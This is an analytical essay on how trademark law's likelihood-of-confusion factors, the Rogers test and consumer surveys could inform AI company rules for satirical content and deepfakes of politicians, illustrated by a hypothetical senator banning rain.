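# Using Trademark Law's Confusion Tests to Set AI Rules for Satire of Public Figures

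## Satire, confusion and the rules that govern AI models

Satire is work that ridicules a person, an institution or an idea, usually through exaggeration or irony. A reader who takes it literally will believe something false. Politicians have long been common targets, and anyone can now ask an AI assistant to write the article, draw the cartoon, imitate the voice or produce the film. The companies that build these assistants have to decide which requests to fulfil and in what form, so they need a way to distinguish a joke that most people will recognise from a fake that many people will believe.

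Trademark law is one possible source of a method. Judges in trademark disputes regularly weigh a list of factors, and often consumer surveys, to decide whether the public is likely to be confused. However, they developed these methods for brands and advertisements, and brand owners worry about a different kind of confusion than senators do.

### Satire, parody and deepfakes

Parody imitates a recognisable original to comment on it or mock it. Examples include an actor copying a president's voice and gestures, or a student magazine printing a fake front page in a national newspaper's typeface. Much satire of politicians is parody. The imitation has to be close enough for the audience to recognise its subject, but each added resemblance makes it easier to mistake for the real thing.

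Public figures are people prominent in public affairs. The term also covers film stars and business leaders, but political satire mainly concerns office-holders and candidates.

Satirists have mocked the powerful from Chaucer and Voltaire to late-night television. Their work makes those in authority less imposing and can carry criticism where open dissent is dangerous. Lawmakers and courts give satire wide protection. Ullrich writes in *Is This Video Real?* (2021), an article on trademark law and manipulated video, that a wholesale ban on deepfakes would violate the free-speech guarantee in the First Amendment to the US Constitution. The European Union's AI Act requires people who use AI professionally to label the deepfakes they make, but the duty is lighter for evidently satirical work, as Radel-Cormann explains in *AI Act greenlighted by the Council of the EU* (2024). The maker need only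 disclose, in an appropriate manner, that AI generated or altered the content. Whether a work is "evidently" satirical can depend on the audience, since some people may miss a joke that others find obvious.

A deepfake is a realistic image, audio recording or video, made or altered by AI, that shows a real person doing or saying what they did not. This definition leaves out the maker's motive. Many academic definitions include it. Liu, Padmanabhan and Viswanathan (2025), in *What Exactly is a Deepfake?*, reviewed 826 papers and found 659 that defined the term, either outright or by implication. Deceptive purposes appeared in 94.7% of those definitions and non-deceptive ones in only 16.7%, with some papers in both groups. (An AI model did the sorting, and the researchers checked by hand the 120 papers where its reasoning and its answer disagreed.)

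It makes more sense to define "deepfake" without reference to motive, because a satirist with no wish to deceive can still produce a clip that deceives. If the definition required an intent to deceive, "satirical deepfake" would be close to a contradiction in terms. The European Commission (2026) also leaves motive out in its guidelines on the AI Act. The Act defines a deepfake as an AI-made or AI-altered image, recording or video that resembles something real, such as a person, place or event, and that "would falsely appear to a person to be authentic or truthful". The Commission treats that as an objective question, so content can qualify even if its maker never meant to mislead anyone.

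Creators of AI-made political content often don't hide their use of AI. *Generative Propaganda* (2025), a study covering Taiwan and India, found relatively few deepfakes, although people who work against political manipulation had expected mostly deceptive fakes of candidates and events. The study calls humorous or flattering AI portrayals "soft fakes" and distinguishes obvious uses of AI from hidden ones. Some creators disclosed their use of AI with a watermark or label. More often they relied on a cartoonish or hyperrealistic look, which works only if viewers recognize that look as a sign of AI.

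### A senator bans rain

Suppose a user asks an AI assistant for a mock news item in which a sitting senator announces a ban on rain. The senator is a real person who has announced nothing of the kind. The user might want the item in any of these forms:

- (a) a written article in the style of a news report;
- (b) a cartoon;
- (c) a photorealistic video clip with a clone of the senator's voice.

The joke is the same in each form, but the audience gets different cues that it is a joke. People can recognize a cartoon before they read the caption. The clip shows a politician making an announcement, which is an ordinary sight, so all of the absurdity has to come from the words.

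The user knows the item is a joke because they asked for one. People who see it later may not, since they may see it as a repost without the caption, as a ten-second clip from the middle, or in a feed among real news. An assistant that considers only whether its user is confused will always find no confusion, even when later viewers may be misled.

Ullrich describes a deepfake released by the Belgian party then known as sp.a, in which Donald Trump mocked Belgium for staying in the Paris climate agreement. The party wanted to prompt domestic action on climate change and said the lip movements made it clear that the speech was not genuine. Many Belgian viewers nevertheless thought the video was real and were angry that an American president was interfering in Belgian policy. The same article gives a milder example, a 2020 insurance commercial that made the sports presenter Kenny Mayne look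 decades younger and had him predict, in what appeared to be 1998 footage, a documentary that would come out in 2020. Its creators said they had tried to make the joke clear enough to avoid tricking anyone, but press reports indicated that some viewers were confused at first.

Neither case shows how many viewers were fooled, and journalists can find angry viewers more easily than amused ones. But both show that a maker's confidence in a joke is poor evidence of what the audience will understand. The European Commission takes this into account in its reading of the AI Act. Under that reading, whether content falsely appears authentic depends on the audience the maker intends, the audience the maker can reasonably foresee, and what those people expect to see in that setting.

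### What trademark law means by confusion

A trademark is a word, name, logo or other sign that tells buyers who makes or stands behind a product. Buyers rely on these signs, so a rival who copies one can sell them something they did not mean to buy and damage the original maker's reputation. Courts in trademark cases therefore ask whether there is a "likelihood of confusion", meaning that an appreciable number of ordinary people would probably be mistaken about a product's source, sponsorship or approval.

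Section 43(a)(1)(A) of the Lanham Act, the main US trademark statute, is the part most relevant to political satire. It applies to a person who, in connection with goods or services, uses a name, symbol or false representation that is likely to confuse people about that person's "affiliation, connection, or association" with someone else. It also applies to confusion over whether someone else originated, sponsored or approved the goods. As Ullrich recounts, the provision began as a rule against false geographic labels, such as Canadian perfume sold as "Parfum de France". Courts gradually extended it to cover a person's face and voice.

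In the leading example, the film director Woody Allen sued a video rental chain over a 1980s advertisement in which a look-alike smiled at the camera and held up the chain's membership card. The look-alike did not endorse anything in words, but Allen won without a trial. The court reasoned that the mere presence of someone so famous in an advertisement implies an endorsement. A plaintiff in such a case need only show that people are likely to believe the celebrity sponsored or approved the product, not that they think the celebrity made it.

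Ullrich argues that the same claim suits politicians misrepresented by deepfakes, because confusion is the main harm deepfakes do. Ullrich acknowledges that a law about confusion cannot reach pornographic deepfakes of celebrities, which humiliate their targets even though viewers almost certainly know the videos are fake. Similarly, a confusion test could help an AI company sort believable satire from obvious satire, but the company would still need separate rules for sexual content, threats and harassment.

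### Three different mistakes

People can misunderstand a piece of satire in more than one way, and the differences affect what a test should measure.

Source confusion is the mistaken belief that the depicted person made, approved or is connected with the work. A viewer of the rain cartoon makes this mistake if they assume that the senator's own campaign commissioned it as self-mockery, even if they know that rain is still legal.

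Factual confusion is the mistaken belief that the depicted event happened, or that a fabricated recording is authentic. A reader who finishes the rain article and believes that the senator has announced the ban is factually confused. The reader may have no view on whether the senator approved the article, and probably assumes that a reporter wrote it. Within this category, the European Commission distinguishes authenticity, which concerns whether content is what it purports to be in its source or how it was made, from truthfulness, which concerns whether its claims are correct. A cloned voice reading out a statement that the senator really did publish would be truthful but inauthentic.

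The remaining mistake is to misread whom the satirist is mocking. Jonathan Swift's *A Modest Proposal* (1729) has a narrator who recommends that the Irish poor sell their children as food. A reader who thinks Swift shares the narrator's contempt for the poor has mistaken the target, though that reader may not believe that anyone is eating children. Similarly, one person might think the rain item mocks a senator who wants to regulate everything, and another might think it mocks voters who expect the government to fix the weather. Misreading the target gives nobody a false belief about what the senator did or said. The mistake needs its own name because researchers who ask only whether people "got the joke" will count misread targets together with believed events, and so overstate how many people the satire deceived.

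Trademark law mostly measures source confusion, which is confusion about who made or approved an item. The people who write rules for satire mostly worry about factual confusion, such as a voter believing that the announcement took place. Few of them would worry about a voter who thinks that the senator's office paid for a cartoon. A trademark-style survey would measure source confusion, so a low figure would not show how many respondents believed the ban was real.

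In realistic video the two mistakes tend to occur together. A viewer who takes the rain clip for authentic footage is wrong about both the event and the senator's part in making the recording. Ullrich relies on this overlap in describing the confused viewer as one who believes that the person shown is "engaging in or endorsing" the fabricated conduct. The reasoning is persuasive for a cloned voice and face but much weaker for the written article, which could fool every reader about the ban without persuading any of them that the senator helped write it. Anyone who applies trademark law's methods to satire will therefore have to change the question they ask the public, at least for text.

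### Where a rule can sit

An AI company that settles on a rule for satire also has to decide where to put it. The three main places differ in what information is available to the person or software applying the rule.

A **model specification** is a developer's document stating how its AI model should behave. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) is a public example. It gives each instruction a level of authority, so that users and developers can override some and not others. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) gives two examples. No user can override the limit on helping to make a bomb, but a user who asks the model to "roast" them should generally get the roast, because the policy against abuse is a default with lower authority. A rule on satire would also need a level of authority, since a ban on cloned voices that any user could switch off would do little. Specifications also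 change often. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* list four updates to the *Model Spec* between September 2025 and August 2026.

A usage policy sets rules for what a developer's customers may do with its service, and the developer enforces these rules partly outside the model. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), effective from 20 November 2026, forbid customers to use a person's likeness without consent "in ways that could confuse authenticity". Customers who break the rules may lose access. The quoted phrase is in effect a short test for factual confusion, but it does not specify whose confusion counts or how many people would have to be confused.

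**Filters and labels in the product** work on requests and finished outputs, whatever the model itself would have done. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* describes a sequence of them for pictures. One check can block a request before generation begins. A monitoring model examines the text and images going in, and then the finished picture before the user sees it. The system also attaches metadata about the image's origin and an invisible watermark. For video, OpenAI's *Sora 2 System Card* describes similar checks on output frames and audio transcripts. Invisible marks help a platform that scans for them, but a person scrolling past the rain clip on a phone can't see them and would need a visible label that survives cropping.

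The gap between the requester and the later audience affects all three. A model has little to go on besides the conversation, and OpenAI acknowledges that its assistant seldom knows what a user intends, where the output will end up or which other safeguards are in place. An output filter can check the finished clip, but it too runs before anyone posts it. Only enforcement of the usage policy can respond to later events, such as a customer stripping the label from the rain clip and passing it off as news, and by then people may already have believed it. OpenAI similarly finds spam and scams hard to address through model behaviour, because the violation lies in how people use the content after the model has generated it. A rule that a model applies when it receives a request must therefore rely on a prediction about the later audience.

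## The factors courts weigh in deciding whether the public is likely to be confused

A judge cannot question every shopper, so US courts estimate likely confusion from a list of factors. Each federal appeals court, known as a circuit, has its own list. Beebe (2006), in *An Empirical Study of the Multifactor Tests for Trademark Infringement*, counted thirteen versions of this multi-factor test, with six to thirteen factors each. All derive from a 1938 summary of US tort law, but their details often depend on what the parties happened to argue in the case where a circuit first settled its list.

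### Three lists of factors

Judge Friendly wrote one of the most influential lists of factors in *Polaroid Corp. v. Polarad Electronics Corp.* (1961), after the camera company Polaroid sued an electronics firm with a similar name. The Second Circuit, which covers New York, still uses it. The Ninth Circuit, which covers California and other western states, set out its own list in *AMF v. Sleekcraft Boats* (1979), a dispute between the makers of Slickcraft and Sleekcraft boats.

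The Ninth Circuit later adapted the *Sleekcraft* list to people in *Downing v. Abercrombie & Fitch* (2001). The clothing company had printed photographs of well-known surfers in its catalogue without their permission. The court let the surfers' claim proceed because a jury could reasonably find that the company meant to suggest an endorsement.

The legal website Likelihood of Confusion gives the *Polaroid* factors in plain wording, and Ullrich lists the *Downing* factors. Side by side, the three tests look like this:

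| *Polaroid* (1961) | *Sleekcraft* (1979) | *Downing* (2001) |
|---|---|---|
| Strength of the trademark | Strength of the trademark | How well the product's intended audience recognises the person |
| Similarity of the marks | Similarity of the marks | Similarity of the likeness to the real person |
| Proximity of the products | Proximity of the products | Relation between the person's fame and the product |
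| Chance that the owner will enter the other market | Chance that either side will expand its product lines | Chance that product lines will expand |
| Actual confusion | Actual confusion | Actual confusion |
| Bad faith in adopting the mark | Intent in choosing the mark | Intent in choosing the person |
| Sophistication of buyers | Type of product and care buyers take | Care buyers take |
| Quality of the products | (none) | (none) |
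| (none) | Marketing channels | Marketing channels |

A mark's **strength** is evidence of how well people already know it. People can mistake a product for a brand's own only if they have heard of the brand, and a famous name comes to mind more easily than an obscure one. The same is true of faces. Ullrich cites a court that rejected a model's claim because too few people recognised her, though another court held that recognition well short of celebrity could be enough. In the earlier example of a mock news item about a ban on rain, most voters in the senator's state would probably know the name, whereas a county commissioner might be unknown to nearly everyone who saw the clip.

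**Similarity** helps courts judge whether people could mistake one thing for another. Judges compare the look, sound and meaning of two marks. When someone imitates a person, they compare the imitation with the original, so a cloned voice and face would count heavily towards confusion and a cartoon much less.

**Proximity** and the chance of expansion help show what people expect the trademark owner to sell. If a whiskey maker's name appears on a set of glasses, buyers may well assume that the company now sells glasses too. When the plaintiff is a person, courts have read the equivalent factor broadly. The Ninth Circuit found that the fame of the game-show host Vanna White was related to Samsung's video recorders because viewers could use them to record game shows. Ullrich argues that a politician's fame is similarly related to a fake video of a political statement, because the politician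 became famous by making public statements.

Courts look at **marketing channels** to judge whether the same people will come across both products, and at **buyer care** to judge how closely they will look. A yacht buyer will probably read the paperwork, but someone scrolling through short videos may give each one a few seconds. The rain clip would reach them through the same feed as real news.

**Actual confusion**, shown by surveys, misdirected letters and customer complaints, is the most direct evidence. **Intent** is indirect evidence. Courts reason that a company that sets out to mislead its customers probably has a good idea of what will mislead them. A lack of intent to mislead is weaker evidence that the public won't be confused, as the Belgian party's fake Trump speech shows.

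The **quality** factor has little to do with confusion. Beebe traces it to Polarad's argument that it had done Polaroid no harm because it ran its business to high standards. Friendly considered the argument, and courts have since been unsure how quality bears on whether people are confused. The Fifth Circuit's list omits a relevant factor, the sophistication of buyers, apparently because that was the issue in dispute when the court wrote the list. Someone designing a new test would have no reason to copy either list in full.

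Judges can also consider context and disclaimers. In the Woody Allen case, the court said that any future advertisement with the look-alike would need a "bold and unequivocal disclaimer" or another way to make completely clear that Allen was not involved. In *Roberts v. Bliss* (2017), a New York court dismissed a claim over an advertisement that covered the plaintiff's image with pictures of life-sized appetisers. The court thought the result so outlandish that a reasonable viewer would recognise it as a parody.

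### How judges use the factors

Courts regularly say that no single factor decides a case. Beebe tested this by collecting 331 federal trial-court opinions from 2000 to 2004 that applied a multi-factor test. For most of the analysis, he used the 192 opinions that followed a trial before a judge or a request for a preliminary injunction, which is an order to stop the disputed use while the case continues.

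Similarity alone predicted the outcome in 173 of the 192 opinions, or 90%, using the rule that the plaintiff wins if the judge finds the marks similar and otherwise loses. Adding the proximity of the products raised the figure to 96%. Checking up to five factors in sequence raised it to 97%, and classifying a case took findings on an average of only 2.22 factors.

| Judge's finding | Opinions | Plaintiff won |
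|---|---|---|
| Marks similar | 121 | 84% |
| Marks not similar | 65 | 0% |
| Defendant intended to confuse | 67 | 97% |
| Evidence of actual confusion | 66 | 92% |
| Products not close | 41 | 1 case |
| Trademark not strong | 53 | 3 cases |

Judges' findings on most of the other factors followed the result. Beebe calls this "stampeding" and measures it by taking the share of factors that the judge found to favour confusion and subtracting the share found to weigh against it. Scores range from −1, when every factor weighs against confusion, to 1, when every factor favours it. The 78 preliminary-injunction opinions that found likely confusion averaged 0.71, and in 28 of them every factor pointed the same way. The 68 that found no likely confusion were more mixed, averaging −0.49.

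The effect was strongest in the 49 opinions where the judge found both an intent to confuse and evidence of actual confusion. In 34 of them, every factor favoured the plaintiff.

Beebe explains the pattern with a theory, developed by the legal scholar Dan Simon and others, that people who begin to lean towards an answer reinterpret the remaining evidence until it fits. Part of the pattern also has a simpler explanation. A company that means to confuse buyers will probably make a closer copy, sell it in the same shops and confuse more people, so the factors would tend to agree even if the judge considered each one independently. Researchers cannot fully separate the two explanations using written opinions, and Beebe warns that his prediction rules do not show the order in which judges reasoned.

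He does not think the shortcuts are irrational. Research on decision-making suggests that people often do well by relying on a few good cues, and he thinks judges probably do too. He is concerned that most appeals courts require trial judges to discuss every factor, including those that did not influence the decision.

The sample covers only disputes that produced a written opinion in the main legal databases, and it leaves out counterfeiting. Plaintiffs won the test in 37% of the Second Circuit opinions and 64% of the Ninth Circuit ones. Beebe takes this to mean that different tests lead to different results, but the two courts may also have heard different kinds of dispute. A later study, *Trademark Confusion Revealed*, likewise finds that a few factors largely decide the outcome. It calls actual confusion, similarity and competitive proximity a "potent trio", and proposes combining them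 with a safe harbour for expressive uses.

These findings apply only partly to satire. Similarity predicts the outcome of ordinary disputes so well largely because a finding that two marks are not alike ends the case. Parody has to resemble its subject, so courts will seldom be able to end a parody case this way, and the factor that best predicts ordinary cases may be of little help. Beebe's data cannot show which factor would replace it, because only seven of the 331 opinions considered a parody defence. The plaintiff won one of those cases.

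### The *Rogers* test

In some cases the free-speech interest decides the matter before the judge reaches the factors. In the leading case, *Rogers v. Grimaldi* (1989), the dancer and actress Ginger Rogers sued over Federico Fellini's film *Ginger and Fred*, about two fictional Italian performers who used to imitate her and Fred Astaire. The Second Circuit ruled for the filmmakers, even though Rogers had survey evidence that the title misled some people.

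The *Rogers* test has two steps. The judge first considers whether the name has any artistic relevance to the work. If it has none, the work gets no special protection. If it has some, the use is lawful unless it "explicitly misleads" people about the source or content of the work. A film falsely billed as an authorised biography would fail this second step, but a title that merely leads some people to guess wrongly would not. The test therefore allows some confusion in order to protect free expression, which the ordinary multi-factor test does less openly.

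Later courts have disagreed over how explicitly a work must mislead. Ullrich describes the second step as a stricter version of the likelihood-of-confusion test. He gives the example of *Age of Hobbits*, a film about early humans whom scientists had nicknamed hobbits. Its makers released it three days before Warner Brothers' Hobbit film, did not tell viewers it was unrelated to Tolkien and left mistaken press coverage uncorrected. The courts found it explicitly misleading. By contrast, the Second Circuit protected *Spy Notes*, a set of parodies with covers modelled on the Cliffs Notes study guides. It reasoned that even a shopper misled by the cover would probably open the book and see the joke before paying.

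Ullrich argues that the makers of realistic deepfakes resemble the makers of *Age of Hobbits*, because they work hard to be believed and viewers may not watch long enough to find the joke. The point about viewers is good, but treating realism as explicitly misleading stretches the *Rogers* test. A lifelike face is not an overt claim of the kind the court was looking for, such as the words "authorised biography".

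The Supreme Court narrowed *Rogers* in *Jack Daniel's v. VIP Products* (2023). VIP sells Bad Spaniels, a squeaky dog toy that imitates a bottle of Jack Daniel's whiskey. According to Loeb & Loeb's *VIP Products LLC v. Jack Daniel's* (2026), *Rogers* does not apply when a company uses someone else's trademark to identify the source of its own goods, as VIP had done. Courts must apply the ordinary confusion analysis to that kind of parody. The Court did not decide whether *Rogers* was sound in other situations.

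This narrowing doesn't affect most satire of politicians. The rain cartoon is about the senator and doesn't use the senator's name as a brand. A satirist who sold T-shirts under a label built on that name would be much closer to VIP's position. Ullrich argued in 2021, when *Rogers* protected parody more broadly, that existing free-speech rules would shield harmless deepfakes. That argument is now somewhat weaker for anyone who turns a politician's identity into a product line.

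### How parody changes the factors

After the Supreme Court's ruling, a federal trial court in Arizona had to apply the ordinary factors to Bad Spaniels. IPWatchdog's *Whiskey, Soup, Parody and Politics* (2025) describes how parody can reverse the usual reading of three of them, as it did in the court's decision of 21 January 2025.

- **Strength.** A famous trademark normally makes confusion more likely. Here the court reasoned that the fame of Jack Daniel's made it easier for buyers to tell the toy from the whiskey and see that it was a joke.
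- **Similarity.** A close resemblance normally favours the plaintiff. The court accepted that a parody cannot work without some resemblance, and gave weight to the humorous differences. Baker Donelson's *Bad Spaniels, Good Law* gives an example: the toy's label reads "Old No. 2" where the whiskey's reads "Old No. 7".
- **Intent.** Deliberate copying normally looks bad for the defendant. The court found that VIP had set out to imitate the bottle but did so in jest, with no aim to deceive.

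The court found no likelihood of confusion and therefore no infringement.

All three reversals depend on buyers noticing the joke. If they do, fame helps them understand the reference and resemblance helps them see what the maker is mocking. If they miss it, both factors make confusion more likely, as they ordinarily would. For viewers who miss the joke in the photorealistic rain clip, the senator's fame makes the announcement newsworthy and the cloned voice makes it credible. A judge or an AI company that gave the clip credit for being a parody before finding out whether viewers recognised it as one would be assuming that they weren't confused.

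The intent factor needs similar care. Anyone could see VIP's purpose by picking up the toy and reading it, but a repost of the rain clip may give no sign of what the clip's maker intended.

Jack Daniel's had also claimed dilution by tarnishment, which is harm to a famous trademark's reputation through an unpleasant association. An owner can win on this ground even if nobody is confused. A Stanford marketing professor testified, based on consumer psychology research, that the toy linked the whiskey with dog faeces. The trial court agreed that this harmed the brand, and it banned further sales. It acknowledged that the crude jokes that helped VIP on confusion also made it liable for tarnishment, because they distinguished the toy from the whiskey but lowered the whiskey's image.

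The Ninth Circuit overturned that part of the decision on 4 August 2026, lifting the ban and ordering judgment for VIP on tarnishment, as Kline reports in *Ninth Circuit Rejects Jack Daniel's Tarnishment Claim Against "Bad Spaniels" Parody*. The court did not fully exempt parodies used as brands, but IP Update's *In the doghouse?* (2026) explains that a product's parodic character remains relevant to whether consumers will form a damaging association with the brand. According to Fenwick's *Ninth Circuit Rules That Dilution Is Mark by Mark*, courts now want consumer evidence about the specific product, and general testimony about consumer psychology is not enough.

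Tarnishment would make a poor model for rules on political satire. Satirists usually intend to lower their target's reputation, and the better the joke works, the stronger the tarnishment claim would be. A senator who looks foolish in the rain cartoon has suffered the harm that satire is meant to cause. Under a confusion test, the senator's complaint would instead be that people believe something false. An AI company that borrows from trademark law should take the rules on confusion but not those on tarnishment. The requirement of evidence about the particular item is worth keeping, since a general theory of how viewers react to fakes reveals little about how they will react to a specific one.

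European Union trade mark law has no express exception for parody. Owners can object to confusing uses, and the owner of a mark with a reputation can also object to a use that exploits or damages that reputation "without due cause". Parodists therefore have to argue that free expression gives them due cause, and German judges have accepted this for works that are not themselves brands. In 2005 the Federal Court of Justice ruled for the seller of a purple postcard that made fun of Milka chocolate with a mock-romantic verse about a cow. In 2015 the same court ordered a designer to give up a registered trade mark showing a leaping poodle, because it took advantage of the fame of Puma's leaping cat. This distinction between commenting on a brand and using the joke as one's own brand resembles the one in *Jack Daniel's*. In Belgium, IKEA sued the Flemish party Vlaams Belang for presenting its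 immigration programme as an "IKEA plan", and in 2023 a Brussels court asked the EU's Court of Justice whether political expression and parody can amount to due cause.

### Applying the law to deepfakes

Ullrich wants people whom a confusing deepfake depicts to be able to sue for "false association", the Lanham Act claim that Woody Allen won. The proposal begins by dividing deepfakes into three classes according to their effects:

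1. **Confusing deepfakes** do harm because viewers believe them. Ullrich's examples include a 2019 video that made Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the US House of Representatives, seem to slur her words. People viewed it more than two million times within about a day. (Its maker slowed down real footage, so it counts as a deepfake only on Ullrich's broad definition, which does not require AI.)
2. **Harmful deepfakes that confuse nobody** injure a person's dignity or privacy, as pornographic fakes do.
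3. **Harmless deepfakes** include a museum's lifelike Salvador Dalí, who talks to visitors, and a clip of Donald Trump giving a speech beside his wife, who has Vladimir Putin's face.

Only videos in the confusing class would be open to a false-association claim. Ullrich accepts that the classes can overlap and that classifying a video may take a lot of investigation. One borderline case is a music video by "Travis Bott", which an advertising agency made with AI in imitation of the rapper Travis Scott. The lyrics are mostly nonsense, but the version on YouTube carried no disclaimer, and a viewer who did not know the background might have thought Scott was involved.

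The proposal has a clear advantage over laws that protect a person's identity as such. Two Ninth Circuit decisions from the same day in 2013 show the difference. Both concerned football video games in which Electronic Arts had used players' likenesses without consent. One player sued for false association and lost under *Rogers*. Others sued under the right of publicity, which gives people control over commercial uses of their identity, and the court allowed their claim to proceed. A publicity claim depends on whether people can identify the person, not on whether they are confused. Satire of a politician nearly always identifies its target, because the joke fails otherwise. A rule based on identifiability would therefore treat the cartoon and the realistic clip alike, while a rule based on confusion could allow the cartoon and restrict the clip.

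Ullrich also chose trademark law for a practical reason. People who post deepfakes are often anonymous, so the website may be the only available defendant. Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act protects websites from defamation claims over what their users post, but it does not limit intellectual property law. When Ullrich wrote, no court had held that Section 230 blocks a false-association claim.

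Suing the website would still be difficult. The plaintiff has to show that the site knew or should have known about the specific fake and kept providing its service. Louis Vuitton won on this basis against a hosting company that had ignored at least eighteen notices. Tiffany lost against eBay because knowing generally that sellers offered counterfeit jewellery was not enough.

### The commercial limit

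To win a false-association case, a plaintiff has to prove four things:

1. the defendant used the plaintiff's identity in commerce;
2. the use was in connection with goods or services;
3. it involved a false or misleading representation of fact;
4. it was likely to confuse people about origin, sponsorship or approval.

Ullrich sees little difficulty with the commerce requirement, because most courts read it as covering anything Congress can regulate, including material on the internet. A realistic fake also misrepresents a fact almost by definition. The main obstacles are the link to goods or services and the preliminary question of who may sue.

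Some courts hear a false-association claim only from a person with a commercial interest in their own identity. The Supreme Court imposed a similar requirement on false-advertising claims in *Lexmark v. Static Control* (2014), and trial courts disagree about whether it also applies to false association. An athlete who sells endorsements can easily meet the requirement, but a private person usually cannot. One woman sued Yahoo because searches for her name led to unsavoury pages, and the courts rejected her claim because she had never marketed her identity and had no plans to.

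Ullrich suggests that politicians have a commercial interest in raising money for their campaigns, which a deepfake could damage, and notes that courts have accepted charitable uses of an identity as commercial. This may persuade some judges, but it makes the claim depend on the politician's commercial interest rather than on the injury. A senator who is retiring and no longer raises money can suffer just as much from a fake as one who is running again. Deceived viewers cannot sue under this provision.

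The requirement that the use be "in connection with" goods or services is harder to meet. Courts have read it both broadly and narrowly. The Second Circuit read it broadly in *United We Stand America v. United We Stand, America New York* (1997). Ross Perot's 1992 presidential campaign had used the name, and a man named Alex Rodriguez later used it for his own political activities. The court treated political organising as a service. It reasoned that otherwise anyone could issue endorsements in the name of the Republican or Democratic Party, and voters would not know what an endorsement meant.

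Other courts require something closer to commercial speech. The Ninth Circuit, for example, rejected a claim by the Bosley Medical Institute against a critic who used its name as the address of a website attacking it.

In *Radiance Foundation v. NAACP* (2015), the Fourth Circuit applied the narrow reading to political mockery. The Radiance Foundation, a Christian organisation, had published an online article accusing the NAACP, a civil rights group, of supporting abortion. The headline changed the group's name to "National Association for the Abortion of Colored People", and the web page had a "Donate" button. The court considered whether the article was an advertisement, whether it referred to a particular product or service and whether Radiance had an economic motive. It concluded that the use of the name had too little to do with the request for donations for the Lanham Act to apply.

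The court also found no likelihood of confusion, reasoning that the satirical name and the commentary after it would soon correct any mistake about who was speaking. This finding covers only source confusion. A reader could know that the NAACP did not write the article and still be misled about what the group supports.

Ullrich distinguishes *Radiance* on the ground that a realistic deepfake is far more likely to confuse people, and adds that many people who post videos earn a share of the advertising revenue. Neither argument fully works. A plaintiff has to show both confusion and a link to goods or services. Under the Fourth Circuit's reading, a person who posts the rain clip for free, with nothing to sell, could deceive a million viewers and still fall outside the statute. The advertising argument covers only some cases, and it may be too broad, because newspapers and television comedies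 also depend on advertising, and very little professional satire would count as noncommercial if that revenue were enough to make speech commercial.

Ullrich also argues that a deepfake can draw donors away from the politician it depicts. The Fourth Circuit accepted a similar argument in 2001, when it ruled against a man who used the address peta.org for a site called "People Eating Tasty Animals", partly because he had kept users from reaching the animal-rights group PETA. In *Radiance*, however, the court confined that reasoning to website addresses.

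False-association law would therefore miss many of the fakes that Ullrich most wants to reach, which weakens the proposal as a basis for lawsuits. This gap matters less to an AI company, which needs no statute to decide what its own model will produce and can consider whether people would be confused even when nobody is selling anything. But the commercial limit also protects speech, since under the narrow reading it keeps criticism and mockery out of court even when some people misunderstand them. A company that drops the limit would have to protect satire in some other way.

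When a campaign does use someone else's brand, the usual trademark test of likely confusion applies. In October 2025 the Campbell's Soup Company sued Shelby Nicole Campbell, a candidate for Congress in Michigan, over promotional material showing a red and white soup can with the words "Soup for Change 2026". She had refused an earlier demand to stop, arguing that the can was protected parody and political speech. According to IPWatchdog, her childhood nickname was "Soup", and some members of the public had wondered whether the company was connected with her campaign. The case settled before a court ruled. Campbell agreed to stop using the design and never to suggest that the company had endorsed her. A voter who misread the can would have been wrong about who supported the candidate, but not about anything she had said or done.

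## Surveys that measure confusion in trademark cases

Trademark owners often pay for surveys because other evidence of actual confusion is hard to find. A buyer who mistakes one brand for another may never notice, and few who do notice complain. A survey expert shows the disputed item to a few hundred people, asks who they think made or approved it, and counts the mistaken answers.

*Reference Guide on Survey Research* (Diamond, Kugler and Druckman, 2025) advises US judges on how to assess survey evidence. It is a chapter of the *Reference Manual on Scientific Evidence*. The Federal Judicial Center and the National Academies released the manual's fourth edition on 31 December 2025, according to the law firm Dechert.

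### Building a confusion survey

The expert first has to decide whose confusion counts, which in most trademark disputes means that of potential buyers. A survey of the wrong people may be worthless. In one case about software for police departments, the respondents used photographs in their police work but had no influence over which software their departments bought. A subtler error would be to survey people at running events about shoe designs. They know more about the designs than ordinary buyers do, so the results would overstate how well the public recognises a design. A survey about the rain clip would have a similar flaw if it covered only subscribers to the senator's newsletter, who know the senator's real positions better than most viewers would.

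Most trademark surveys now find respondents through commercial online panels, whose members sign up to answer questions for payment. The panel company can match the sample to the population on age, sex and income, but not on traits that nobody has measured. Diamond and colleagues consider these panels generally adequate for comparing two randomly assigned groups, but weaker for estimating an exact share of the population. Even a comparison can go wrong if the sample lacks people who would react differently. Familiarity with satirical websites could be an unmeasured trait that matters, since regular readers may recognise a joke that others miss.

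Respondents should encounter the item much as they would in ordinary life. A telephone survey was good enough in a dispute between McDonald's and a restaurant called McBagel's because the restaurant advertised on the radio. A telephone survey would not work for packaging, which people have to see. Online surveys suit items that people normally come across online.

The wording of survey questions can produce confusion that the item did not. Many courts prefer open questions, which people answer in their own words, but these can be leading too. Asking which "company or store" puts out a shirt suggests that the answer cannot be an individual or a website. Closed questions carry further risks. In a dispute over a shampoo commercial, interviewers asked how many brands each woman in a product test had tried. Four of the five answers offered were greater than one, and 95% of those who answered chose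 one of those four. Respondents also tend to agree with whatever a yes-or-no question asserts, and several studies put the resulting inflation at about 10%.

Some respondents will guess to be helpful. Offering an explicit "don't know" option commonly increases the proportion who choose that answer by 20% to 25%, although it may also let less motivated respondents avoid thinking about the question. Neither the interviewers nor the respondents should know who is paying for the survey.

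Finally, someone has to sort the open answers into categories. In a case between Coca-Cola and Tropicana, the plaintiff's expert reported that 43% of respondents thought a commercial portrayed the juice as fresh-squeezed. The judge read the answers and counted no more than 15%. Academic researchers usually give the answers to several coders who don't know the study's purpose. Litigation experts often skip this step for simple questions, because the other side can read the answers for itself. Answers about satire may be harder to sort, because a respondent who writes "sounds like him" about the senator's rain ban may believe the announcement or may be enjoying the joke.

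### The Eveready and Squirt formats

Most confusion surveys follow one of two formats, each named after a court case. In the **Eveready** format, respondents see only the disputed product. Interviewers ask who makes it, why the respondent thinks so and what else the same company makes.

The last question mattered in the original case, *Union Carbide v. Ever-Ready* (1976). Union Carbide made Eveready batteries and sued a company that sold lamps under the name Ever-Ready. When interviewers showed people one of the lamps, almost nobody said Union Carbide made it. But when asked what else the lamp's maker sold, more than half named batteries or another Union Carbide product. The Seventh Circuit accepted this as evidence of confusion because buyers can rely on a brand without knowing which corporation owns it.

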